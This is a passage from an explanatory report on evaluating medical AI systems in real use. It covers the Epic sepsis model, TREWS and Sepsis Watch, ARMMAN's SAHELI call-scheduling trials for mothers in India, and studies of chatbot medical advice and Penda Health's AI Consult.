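Epic objected that the test did not account for the tuning hospitals have to do before using the model. Changing the alert threshold can reduce either false alarms or missed cases, but only by increasing the other. It cannot improve the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds, but retraining the model on a hospital's own patients could.

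Epic's developers and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. No single laboratory test can confirm sepsis, so researchers combine signs of infection with signs of organ failure, and different combinations select different patients. Epic's developers had relied on billing records, which depend on doctors having recognised and treated the condition, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. This difference may explain some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures. But a hospital buys an early warning system to find patients whose sepsis its doctors have not yet recognised, and billing records do not reliably identify those patients.

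### Information that arrives too late

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a patient with a fever at 9:00 a.m. and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The patient gets antibiotics at 9:30, and at 10:00 the latest results meet the formal definition of sepsis. If the alarm goes off at 9:40, a researcher who measures from 10:00 will record a warning 20 minutes early, even though it came 40 minutes after the doctor suspected sepsis.

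The doctor's actions may even have triggered the alarm. An order for a blood culture or antibiotics is a strong sign that someone suspects a serious infection, and a model with access to such orders will learn to use them. It will then predict sepsis quite accurately in stored records, but the staff will learn nothing new from it.

The Michigan researchers examined this in 2024. Epic's model ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture.

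This is a strict test because the model has less information early on, but that is when a warning would be most useful. The early models of the cooling plants had a similar weakness. They predicted energy use well from records of plants run by a fixed rule, but they didn't learn what effect the settings had.

Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so these results apply to the older version. A test of the newer version would need the same time limit. Otherwise, a higher AUC could simply mean that the model is better at detecting what doctors suspect.

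### TREWS and Sepsis Watch

Other alarms have had better results. Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which combines a patient's history with current symptoms and laboratory results. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that TREWS had much higher sensitivity than other AI tools and that more clinicians used it.

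TREWS monitored more than 590,000 patient visits at several hospitals. Among the patients with sepsis it flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to the alert within three hours than when they did not. This is better evidence than an AUC because it measures deaths in real use. But quick responses were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

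An invented example shows how much this could matter. An alert flags 1,000 patients but has no effect on anyone's survival. Of these patients, 600 have typical symptoms and a death rate of 12%, and 400 have confusing symptoms and a death rate of 20%. Clinicians respond quickly to 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the confusing ones.

| | Typical cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
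| Quick response | 480 | 160 | 89.6 | 14.0% |
| No quick response | 120 | 240 | 62.4 | 17.3% |

The difference is 3.3 points, even though the alert had no effect. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but they can't easily reconstruct how puzzling a patient looked to the doctor. The real benefit could be anywhere from zero to more than 3.3 points. The developers also had a stake in the result, because Suchi Saria, senior author on the TREWS studies, founded Bayesian Health.

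At Duke University's hospital, nurses monitor risk scores from a system called Sepsis Watch and phone the doctor about patients who may need treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) cite both Sepsis Watch and TREWS as systems that clinicians came to accept after some initial ambivalence. They suggest that such tools succeed partly because they help staff coordinate and set priorities without replacing their judgement. Clinicians can also easily ignore an alert they distrust.

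However, acceptance does not show that patients do better. The same study notes that early warning systems for sepsis have generally not changed treatment or outcomes, perhaps because they often give clinicians no new information to act on. Festor and colleagues' 2025 simulation study cites an alert for acute kidney injury that had performed well on past records but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

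## Maternal health calls in India: scheduling scarce staff time

The sepsis alarms flagged more patients than hospital staff could usefully check. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, also had too little staff time. Many mothers were losing interest in its free health messages, and its health workers could phone only a small share of them each week. In 2022, ARMMAN began choosing whom to phone with SAHELI, a system it had developed with researchers from Google and Harvard, including Milind Tambe, who started the PAWS patrol project. The team tested the method in randomised trials with thousands of mothers, then tried to find out whether the calls also changed what mothers did for their health.

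### The message service

ARMMAN's service, mMitra, sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded voice message every week until a year after the birth. Each message lasts a minute or two and matches the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line and that about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can call mothers to encourage them to listen or to fix practical problems, such as messages that arrive at a bad time of day. In 2023, about 20,000 women joined each month, and health workers could make about 1,000 calls a week, enough to reach roughly one in five of the women joining.

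The researchers first tried to predict who would drop out. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a model can flag a very large group without showing whom to phone this week. A high risk of dropping out also doesn't mean that a call would help.

### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

SAHELI treats the choice of which mothers to phone as a restless multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler deciding which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. In the restless version, the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them. Each mother corresponds to a machine, and phoning her corresponds to playing it.

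A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Her chance of being engaged the next week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether she receives a call, which gives four probabilities for each mother. The reward is 1 for each engaged mother each week, and the number of calls per week is fixed.

Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers at once would take far too much computing. SAHELI instead uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, which gives each mother a score of her own. Imagine that the planner receives a payment $\lambda$ each week for leaving a mother alone. With no payment, any helpful call is worth making, and with a large enough payment, none is. The Whittle index is the smallest payment at which calling and not calling are equally good:

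$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s, \text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s, \text{call})\}$$

Here $s$ is the mother's current state and $Q_\lambda$ is the total reward, now and later, that the planner expects from her after each choice. Staff phone the mothers with the highest indices.

Suppose mothers A and B both ignored last week's messages, and staff have time to call only one of them. A call would raise A's chance of listening next week from 5% to 10%, and B's from 30% to 60%. A system that ranked mothers by their risk of not listening would choose A, and the expected number of listeners would be 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. Calling B instead would raise it to 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65.

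The index also counts later weeks. Suppose a mother who is listening has an 80% chance of still listening a week later, with or without a call, and each week counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If $p$ is a lapsed mother's chance of returning without a call and $q$ her chance with one, then the long-run value $d$ of having her engaged now instead of lapsed satisfies

$$d = 1 + 0.9\,(0.8 - p)\,d$$

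and her index is

$$W = 0.9\,(q - p)\,d = \frac{0.9\,(q - p)}{1 - 0.9\,(0.8 - p)}$$

This gives 0.14 for A and 0.49 for B, so B gets the call.

Now suppose a call would raise A's chance to 30% instead of 10%. A call would still help B more next week, by 30 percentage points against A's 25. But B may well resume without a call the week after, while A almost certainly won't. A's index rises to 0.69, and A should now get the call. Mate and colleagues classed 48% of the mothers in their first trial as "non-recoverable", meaning that once they stopped listening, they had less than a 20% chance of resuming the next week without a call. In a simulation with many such mothers, a method based only on the next week's gain did worse than picking mothers at random.

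The four probabilities have to be estimated from data, but few mothers had ever received a call. The researchers therefore grouped 4,238 past participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns and pooled the records within each cluster. They matched each new mother to a cluster by the details she gave at registration, such as age, education and income. Each cluster needs only two indices, one for engaged mothers and one for lapsed ones, so a charity with little computing power can look up 80 numbers instead of solving the problem again every week.

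### The first trial: 23,003 mothers

The first trial began in April 2021 and ran for seven weeks. Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups. In the first, staff phoned mothers chosen by the bandit system. In the second, staff phoned mothers in order of enrolment, a simple rotation that charities often use. Both groups got about 225 calls a week. Mothers in all three groups could request a call from ARMMAN, and the third group got no other calls from it. The staff making the calls did not know which group a mother belonged to.

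The researchers measured engagement losses by counting how many fewer mothers were engaged each week than at the start, then adding up the weekly counts. If 100 mothers are engaged at the start, 90 a week later and 85 the week after that, the total loss is 10 + 15 = 25.

The group without calls lost 1,944 mother-weeks of engagement. The group scheduled by the bandit system lost 622 fewer (32%), and the rotation group lost 101 fewer (5.2%). Each of these two groups received about 1,575 calls, so each call added roughly 0.4 weeks of engagement under the bandit system and 0.06 under rotation.

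A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. In the comparisons with no calls, the p-value was 0.044 for the bandit system and 0.74 for rotation. The bandit group had 28.3% fewer losses than the rotation group, but this result is less certain, with a p-value of 0.098. Mate and colleagues count it as significant by using a looser threshold of 0.1.

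The two methods selected very different mothers for calls. In the first week, every call in the bandit group went to a lapsed mother, compared with 64% of calls in the rotation group. By week seven, 31.2% of the lapsed mothers called under the bandit system were engaged, compared with 13.7% under rotation. These percentages alone don't show that the calls worked, because the bandit system selected mothers who were predicted to respond, and some of them might have returned anyway. Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem.

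The p-values need some caution. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* that standard tests assume each person's result is independent of the others', but when the number of calls is fixed, a mother gets one only if enough others have lower indices. Comparing whole groups also adds noise, since most mothers in the first trial got no call under any method. Boehmer and colleagues compare the mothers the system chose with those it would have chosen in the group without calls. In their tests, this usually cut the margin of error by more than half.

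### The second trial: worse predictions, better decisions

The system in the first trial estimated each mother's probabilities as accurately as possible, then calculated the indices from them. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) proposed training the prediction model to improve the final choices instead, an approach called decision-focused learning. During training, the computer calculates the indices from the model's predictions, estimates from past records how much engagement the resulting calls would produce, and adjusts the model to raise that estimate. The estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, the method that proved so unreliable for the AI Clinician, but here the researchers later tested the resulting policy on real people.

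*Case Study*, by Verma, Mate and colleagues, describes the test, a randomised trial with 9,000 mothers who had registered between April and June 2022. A decision-focused model chose which mothers to call in one group of 3,000, a two-stage model chose them in another, and the third group got no calls. Staff made 300 calls a week in each of the first two groups for six weeks, and the researchers followed all the mothers for four more weeks.

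| | Two-stage model | Decision-focused model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the predicted probabilities, all mothers | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average error, mothers who should have been called | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of the model's top choices who should have been called | 22% | 41% |
| Engagement losses prevented (of 1,765 without calls) | 181 | 560 |
| Reduction in losses | 10% | 31% |
| p-value compared with no calls | 0.48 | 0.024 |

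The researchers worked out who should have been called afterwards, from how the mothers behaved during the trial.

The decision-focused model made less accurate predictions overall but prevented three times as many losses. This can happen when its errors still leave the right mother ranked first. Suppose staff can call only one of two mothers, and a call would raise C's chance of listening by 10 percentage points and D's by 20. If a model predicts gains of 16 points for C and 14 for D, it is off by only 6 points for each, but staff using it would call C. If another model predicts 30 for C and 50 for D, it is off by 20 and 30 points, but staff would call D, who gains twice as much.

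Prediction errors matter only when they change who gets a call, but a two-stage model is trained to reduce errors equally for every mother, including the many whom staff would never phone. The decision-focused model was slightly more accurate for the mothers at the top of the true ranking, and it separated mothers worth calling from the rest more sharply. Similarly, when Google's cooling team removed inputs from BCOOLER's networks, the networks became less accurate on recorded data but better at choosing settings.

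Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed this trial with their more reliable method and confirmed its conclusions. The size of the advantage is still uncertain. A two-stage system cut losses by 32% in the first trial, but a different one cut them by only 10% in the second. The second system used a neural network instead of clusters, which may explain some of the gap, but part of it could easily be chance. A charity that repeated either trial would probably get a different percentage.

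### Does listening change health behaviour?

ARMMAN wants healthier mothers and babies, but SAHELI's reward uses engagement as a proxy and counts only whether somebody stayed on the line for 30 seconds. Earlier studies had linked regular listening to better knowledge and infant care, but they did not show that the extra listening produced by SAHELI's calls would have the same benefit.

An early attempt to find out was inconclusive. In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) surveyed mothers from a trial that began in late 2022. Among those who responded, a call increased total listening time over the next 12 messages by an average of 89 seconds (95% confidence interval 46 to 133). Mothers who got calls also had higher overall scores on the health survey, but the p-value was 0.13. The health comparison included only called mothers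 whose listening had risen relative to others', paired with similar mothers from the control group. This selection tends to exaggerate the calls' benefit.

A second study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), had clearer questions and a better comparison. It divided 34,453 mothers, in three cohorts by month of registration, into a group that could receive calls and a control group that could not. The decision-focused system chose about 35% of the active mothers in the first group for a call. It also listed the mothers it would have chosen in the control group, so that the researchers could compare the two sets of mothers.

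Interviewers who did not know which group a mother was in then phoned 3,024 of the chosen mothers about three months after their due dates. According to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, a summary of the whole project, somebody answered in 2,555 cases and the interviewers completed 1,554 interviews, or 51%. Both papers highlight three results:

| Answer | No call | Call | p-value |
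|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Both papers describe all three as statistically significant, but the iron result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If the calls had no effect on iron use, a difference this large would still appear in about one study in ten.

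The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. An answer counted as correct only if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, so a mother who accurately remembered a lower weight got no credit. When the interviewers asked only whether mothers knew the weight, 99% in both groups said yes. The difference therefore concerns how heavy the babies were, or how heavy their mothers said they were, although Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues present it as a sign that mothers knew more about their babies' health. Heavier babies would be a more important benefit than better recall, but the study was not designed to measure birth weight.

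The paper reports p-values for 22 questions, which weakens all three results. If the calls had no effect, about 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 p-values would still fall below 0.05 by chance, and the study found two. If the questions were independent, chance alone would produce two or more about 30% of the time. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of questions, giving 0.05/22 ≈ 0.002, and none of the results passes. Mothers who got calls did score higher on 15 of the 22 questions, though mostly by small margins. They were no better at naming the pill that prevents anaemia (43.1% against 45.7% in the control group), and they had taken no more iron or calcium during pregnancy.

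The published comparison also leaves out the third cohort, which included more than a third of the mothers and showed no significant difference between the groups. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues explain that these mothers already listened more, so extra messages may have taught them little. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. A new study could test it by predicting in advance which mothers would benefit.

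The two groups were also selected differently. In the group that got calls, the researchers surveyed only mothers who had answered the health worker's call, 3,469 of the 4,495 chosen. They could not do the same for the control group, because nobody had called those mothers. Women who reliably answer calls may also be more likely to take their tablets. Both groups had to answer the survey, which reduces this difference but may not remove it. The researchers also paired mothers with similar Whittle indices, but this does not directly account for the difference.

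Even if the calcium result is real, the extra listening may not have caused it. It came to only a minute and a half of messages over three months, and the conversation with a health worker may have had more effect. Because the control group got no calls, the study can't show whether calling the mothers SAHELI chose improved health behaviour more than making the same number of calls in rotation would have. The evidence that well-chosen calls keep mothers listening is much stronger than the evidence that they change health behaviour.

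### Running the system every week

ARMMAN started using SAHELI in April 2022. At the start of each week, the software sent health workers, through a mobile app, a list of mothers to phone. The workers tried each mother up to three times and decided what to say. Verma, Singh and colleagues write that even a successful pilot had to be changed before going into full use, and much of the extra work concerned data.

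Some groups of mothers seemed to stop listening all at once and then return. During field visits, health workers helped the researchers understand that network outages were the cause. The team then removed groups from the training data if their average engagement jumped by more than 20% within a week. In other cases, mothers appeared to have lost interest because the phone number was wrong or the woman was not pregnant. A call could not help in these cases, so the system skipped anyone who had not listened to a message in the past six weeks. This rule saves calls, but it presumably also excludes some mothers who have given up on the service.

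The pilot had allowed a second call after three weeks. A first call brought back 30% of lapsed mothers, but a repeat call so soon brought back only 20%. The team and ARMMAN's experts therefore lengthened the gap to 12 weeks. Modelling the longer gap exactly would have slowed the calculation of the indices, so the researchers treated the gap as permanent, which made that step 25 times faster.

The system's results once became poor because ARMMAN had changed the structure of its database. The software could not detect the change, but people who knew the mothers could see that a list looked odd. Verma, Singh and colleagues concluded that the charity's staff had to be equally involved in checking the output, and the two teams improved their documentation and agreed on stricter tests. They also checked whether the system favoured poorer and less educated women, which ARMMAN wanted but the reward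 did not include. Women with little or no schooling made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those chosen for calls.

The benefit held up in deployment. Over 12 weeks, a sample of 5,000 mothers served by SAHELI had 30.5% fewer engagement losses than a comparable group that got no calls. The extra exposure was small, though. Verma, Singh and colleagues report a 46.4% increase in "content exposure", meaning that listening time fell by 46.4% less than in the other group. The difference averaged about 12 seconds per mother, including those who got no call. The quarter who had listened least before gained 39 seconds.

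A later survey suggests how the calls worked. Of 134 women who remembered a call from a year earlier, about half said they listened more because they now knew more about the service. Another 21% credited a practical change, such as a corrected delivery date, a better time slot or a new phone number, and 22% said the call had not really helped.

By 2023, SAHELI had served 130,000 mothers, and the team expected to reach a million by the end of that year. The total reported for the whole project is just over 350,000. The service's size was one limit on growth. ARMMAN also runs Kilkari, a much larger message programme, with India's health ministry, but SAHELI could not be used there without changes. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) explains that Kilkari has records of listening but not the personal details SAHELI needs to place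 a new mother in a cluster. The paper introduces a different system, CHAHAK, which uses only the listening records and can choose among several kinds of intervention.

The research project ended in summer 2025. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues do not say whether ARMMAN kept using SAHELI afterwards. mMitra continues, and ARMMAN describes it as an "urban sandbox" for testing ideas before introducing them in Kilkari.

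## Language models and medical advice: test scores and results with people

Most of the systems described so far did one job, and their developers needed a simulator or records of that job to build them. A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of general text and can answer questions on almost any subject with little or no extra training. Some score well enough to pass medical licensing exams. Because these models aren't trained in a simulator, they can't fail through a mismatch between the simulator and the clinic, but someone still has to describe the problem to the model and decide what to do with its answer.

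### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people in the UK could judge medical problems with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could arise in daily life, such as a sudden, severe headache during a night at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed where the best course of action fell on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

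The researchers recruited 1,298 adults online between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine they were the patient. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they based it on. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

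| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| The participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

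The chatbots did not help people choose the best course of action. People chose it 43% of the time across all four groups, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. Chatbot users were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

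The gap in scores between the models and their users is probably a little smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so the scoring favoured longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also paid £2.25 to respond to invented symptoms, and people who are really ill may try harder or may panic. Neither point explains why the control group, who did the same task for the same pay, did better than the people using the models.

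### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

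Two other participants had a scenario about a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It correctly told the first to seek emergency care, but wrongly told the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked about it. Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency in the model, even though the two descriptions differed on this point.

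Doctors spend much of a consultation on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients first say and what a model needs the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Participants also had trouble telling which of the models' suggestions were right. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model could offer.

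The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Another advised someone in the UK to call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

A rough calculation suggests that better questions from the model would solve only part of the problem. A relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants named one, so at best about half of the conversations that raised a relevant condition led to a correct answer. If the models had raised one 95% of the time and people had still named one in half of those conversations, about 48% of participants would have answered correctly, roughly the same as in the control group. The calculation ignores conditions that people thought of themselves, but it shows that much depends on how a model presents its answer.

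### Why simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often test medical chatbots with exam questions or with another language model playing the patient. Bean and colleagues used both methods. They scored the three models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

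To simulate patients, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three models and answer the same two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

The test with simulated patients was too easy, and it was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find harder. Scenarios in which simulated patients named the right conditions were no easier for people, and the relationship was weak for the course of action. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best action or none did.

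*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) offers a likely explanation, although it covers customers asking an automated agent for help rather than patients seeking medical advice. Only 1% of messages from a GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 29% from real people. The simulators were also more polite and included more specific information in their messages. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and tends to relay it in an orderly way, so this kind of test hardly covers the point where real conversations broke down.

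The same weakness affects training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an assistant on conversations with a language model playing the user. The assistant's reward rose in those conversations, but people preferred it to the version without this training only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points), which is indistinguishable from chance. Language models can learn medical facts without a simulator, but developers who use simulators to train them to talk to people run the same risk as Pensieve, which learned from the wrong network traces.

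### An adviser that nobody has to ask

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the officers' work.

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The January 2025 version runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a short explanation. Green appears as a tick and needs no action. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up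 that the clinician has to acknowledge, but they don't have to change their decision. Clinicians no longer have to think of a question, but the model still receives only what someone has typed into the record.

Penda's staff arrived at this design through trial and error. At first they considered checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Early versions also gave too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so the team relaxed the threshold for those alerts to avoid the kind of fatigue that false sepsis alarms cause. They added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians kept waiting in case a warning appeared.

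Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compares 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in the background without showing its alerts, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

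### The first month and the coaching that followed

Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. In the first weeks this share was 35–40% in both groups, which meant the alerts were changing very little. Penda's reviewers found the alerts mostly sound.

Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once, so its advice arrived after the clinician had made a decision. Earlier tests had missed this problem. Engineers rewrote the software to bring the average reply time under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to type during the visit and wait for the tool's check before moving on.

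From March, Penda actively promoted the tool. An experienced colleague at each clinic gave weekly advice, and training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved someone's care. Managers showed clinicians their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

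The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

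Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits in the later period. Together with the relative reduction, this gives the error rate without the tool:

$$\frac{1/13.9}{0.127} \approx 0.57$$

The tool therefore reduced treatment errors from about 57% of visits to 49%. By the same calculation, it reduced diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%, so most errors of both kinds remained.

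Korom and colleagues credit the larger effect in the later months to the coaching. This is plausible, and the fall in unresolved alerts supports it. But the software had also become faster, the team had improved its instructions to the model, and clinicians had had a month of practice. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. To measure the effect of coaching separately, Penda would have had to give some clinicians the improved tool without coaching.

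### Who graded the visits

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and its employees wrote the paper with employees of Penda. OpenAI also selected the 108 physicians who graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about a tool, which protects against deliberate favouritism.

The physicians graded the written record and never saw the patient. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end its users were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now wrote down the answers would seem to have improved. This could explain much of the gain in history-taking. It explains the gain in treatment less well, since the physicians also marked fewer visits for the wrong medication.

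Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39%. Of these, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Patients' reactions are also a doubtful measure of good care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for help (7.9% compared with 12.3%), presumably because they got the medicines they wanted.

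The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. During the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts that correctly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen.

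### A randomised trial of patients' outcomes

A second trial at Penda began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) covers 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded this trial, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

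The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, unplanned hospital care and a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference is statistically significant.

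The two figures can differ in direction because the AI and control groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the control group. Suppose the failure rate at clinic A is 4% without the tool and 3.2% with it, and the rate at clinic B is 1% without it and 0.8% with it. The tool prevents a fifth of failures at both clinics. But if half of the AI group and only 30% of the control group attend clinic A, and the rest attend clinic B, the overall failure rate is 2.0% with the tool and 1.9% without it.

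The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but expecting such a large effect was optimistic, since the earlier study had found only 13% fewer treatment errors. A 13% fall in failures would mean about three fewer per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so it neither confirms nor rules out a benefit of that size. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a study of rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

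The records improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both diagnosis and treatment plan. But there was no detectable difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in how clinicians managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents GPT-4o cost.

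Clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. The physicians judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had pushed hard for its use in March and April. More coaching might have produced a clearer benefit, but no trial has tested that. Some clinicians in the control group may also have kept good habits from using the tool in the earlier study, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

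Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. A clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect (Michigan Public, 2026). "That child would have just gone home," she says. One case is not enough to tell how often this happens, but a child sent home with such a defect might well have been counted as a treatment success two weeks later.

### Which results newer models may change

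Both Penda studies and a third of the chatbot users in the British study used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. OpenAI reports that its later model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's test of health conversations. By March 2026, researchers were testing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now have successors. The accuracy that Bean and colleagues measured for models working alone, especially the 56% average for the course of action, is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

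What people leave out of a message, and whether they act on the reply, should change more slowly, but these habits also depend on the model. A chatbot that always asked when a headache started would get that detail from many people who would not have volunteered it. Better medical knowledge alone would not draw out the missing detail.

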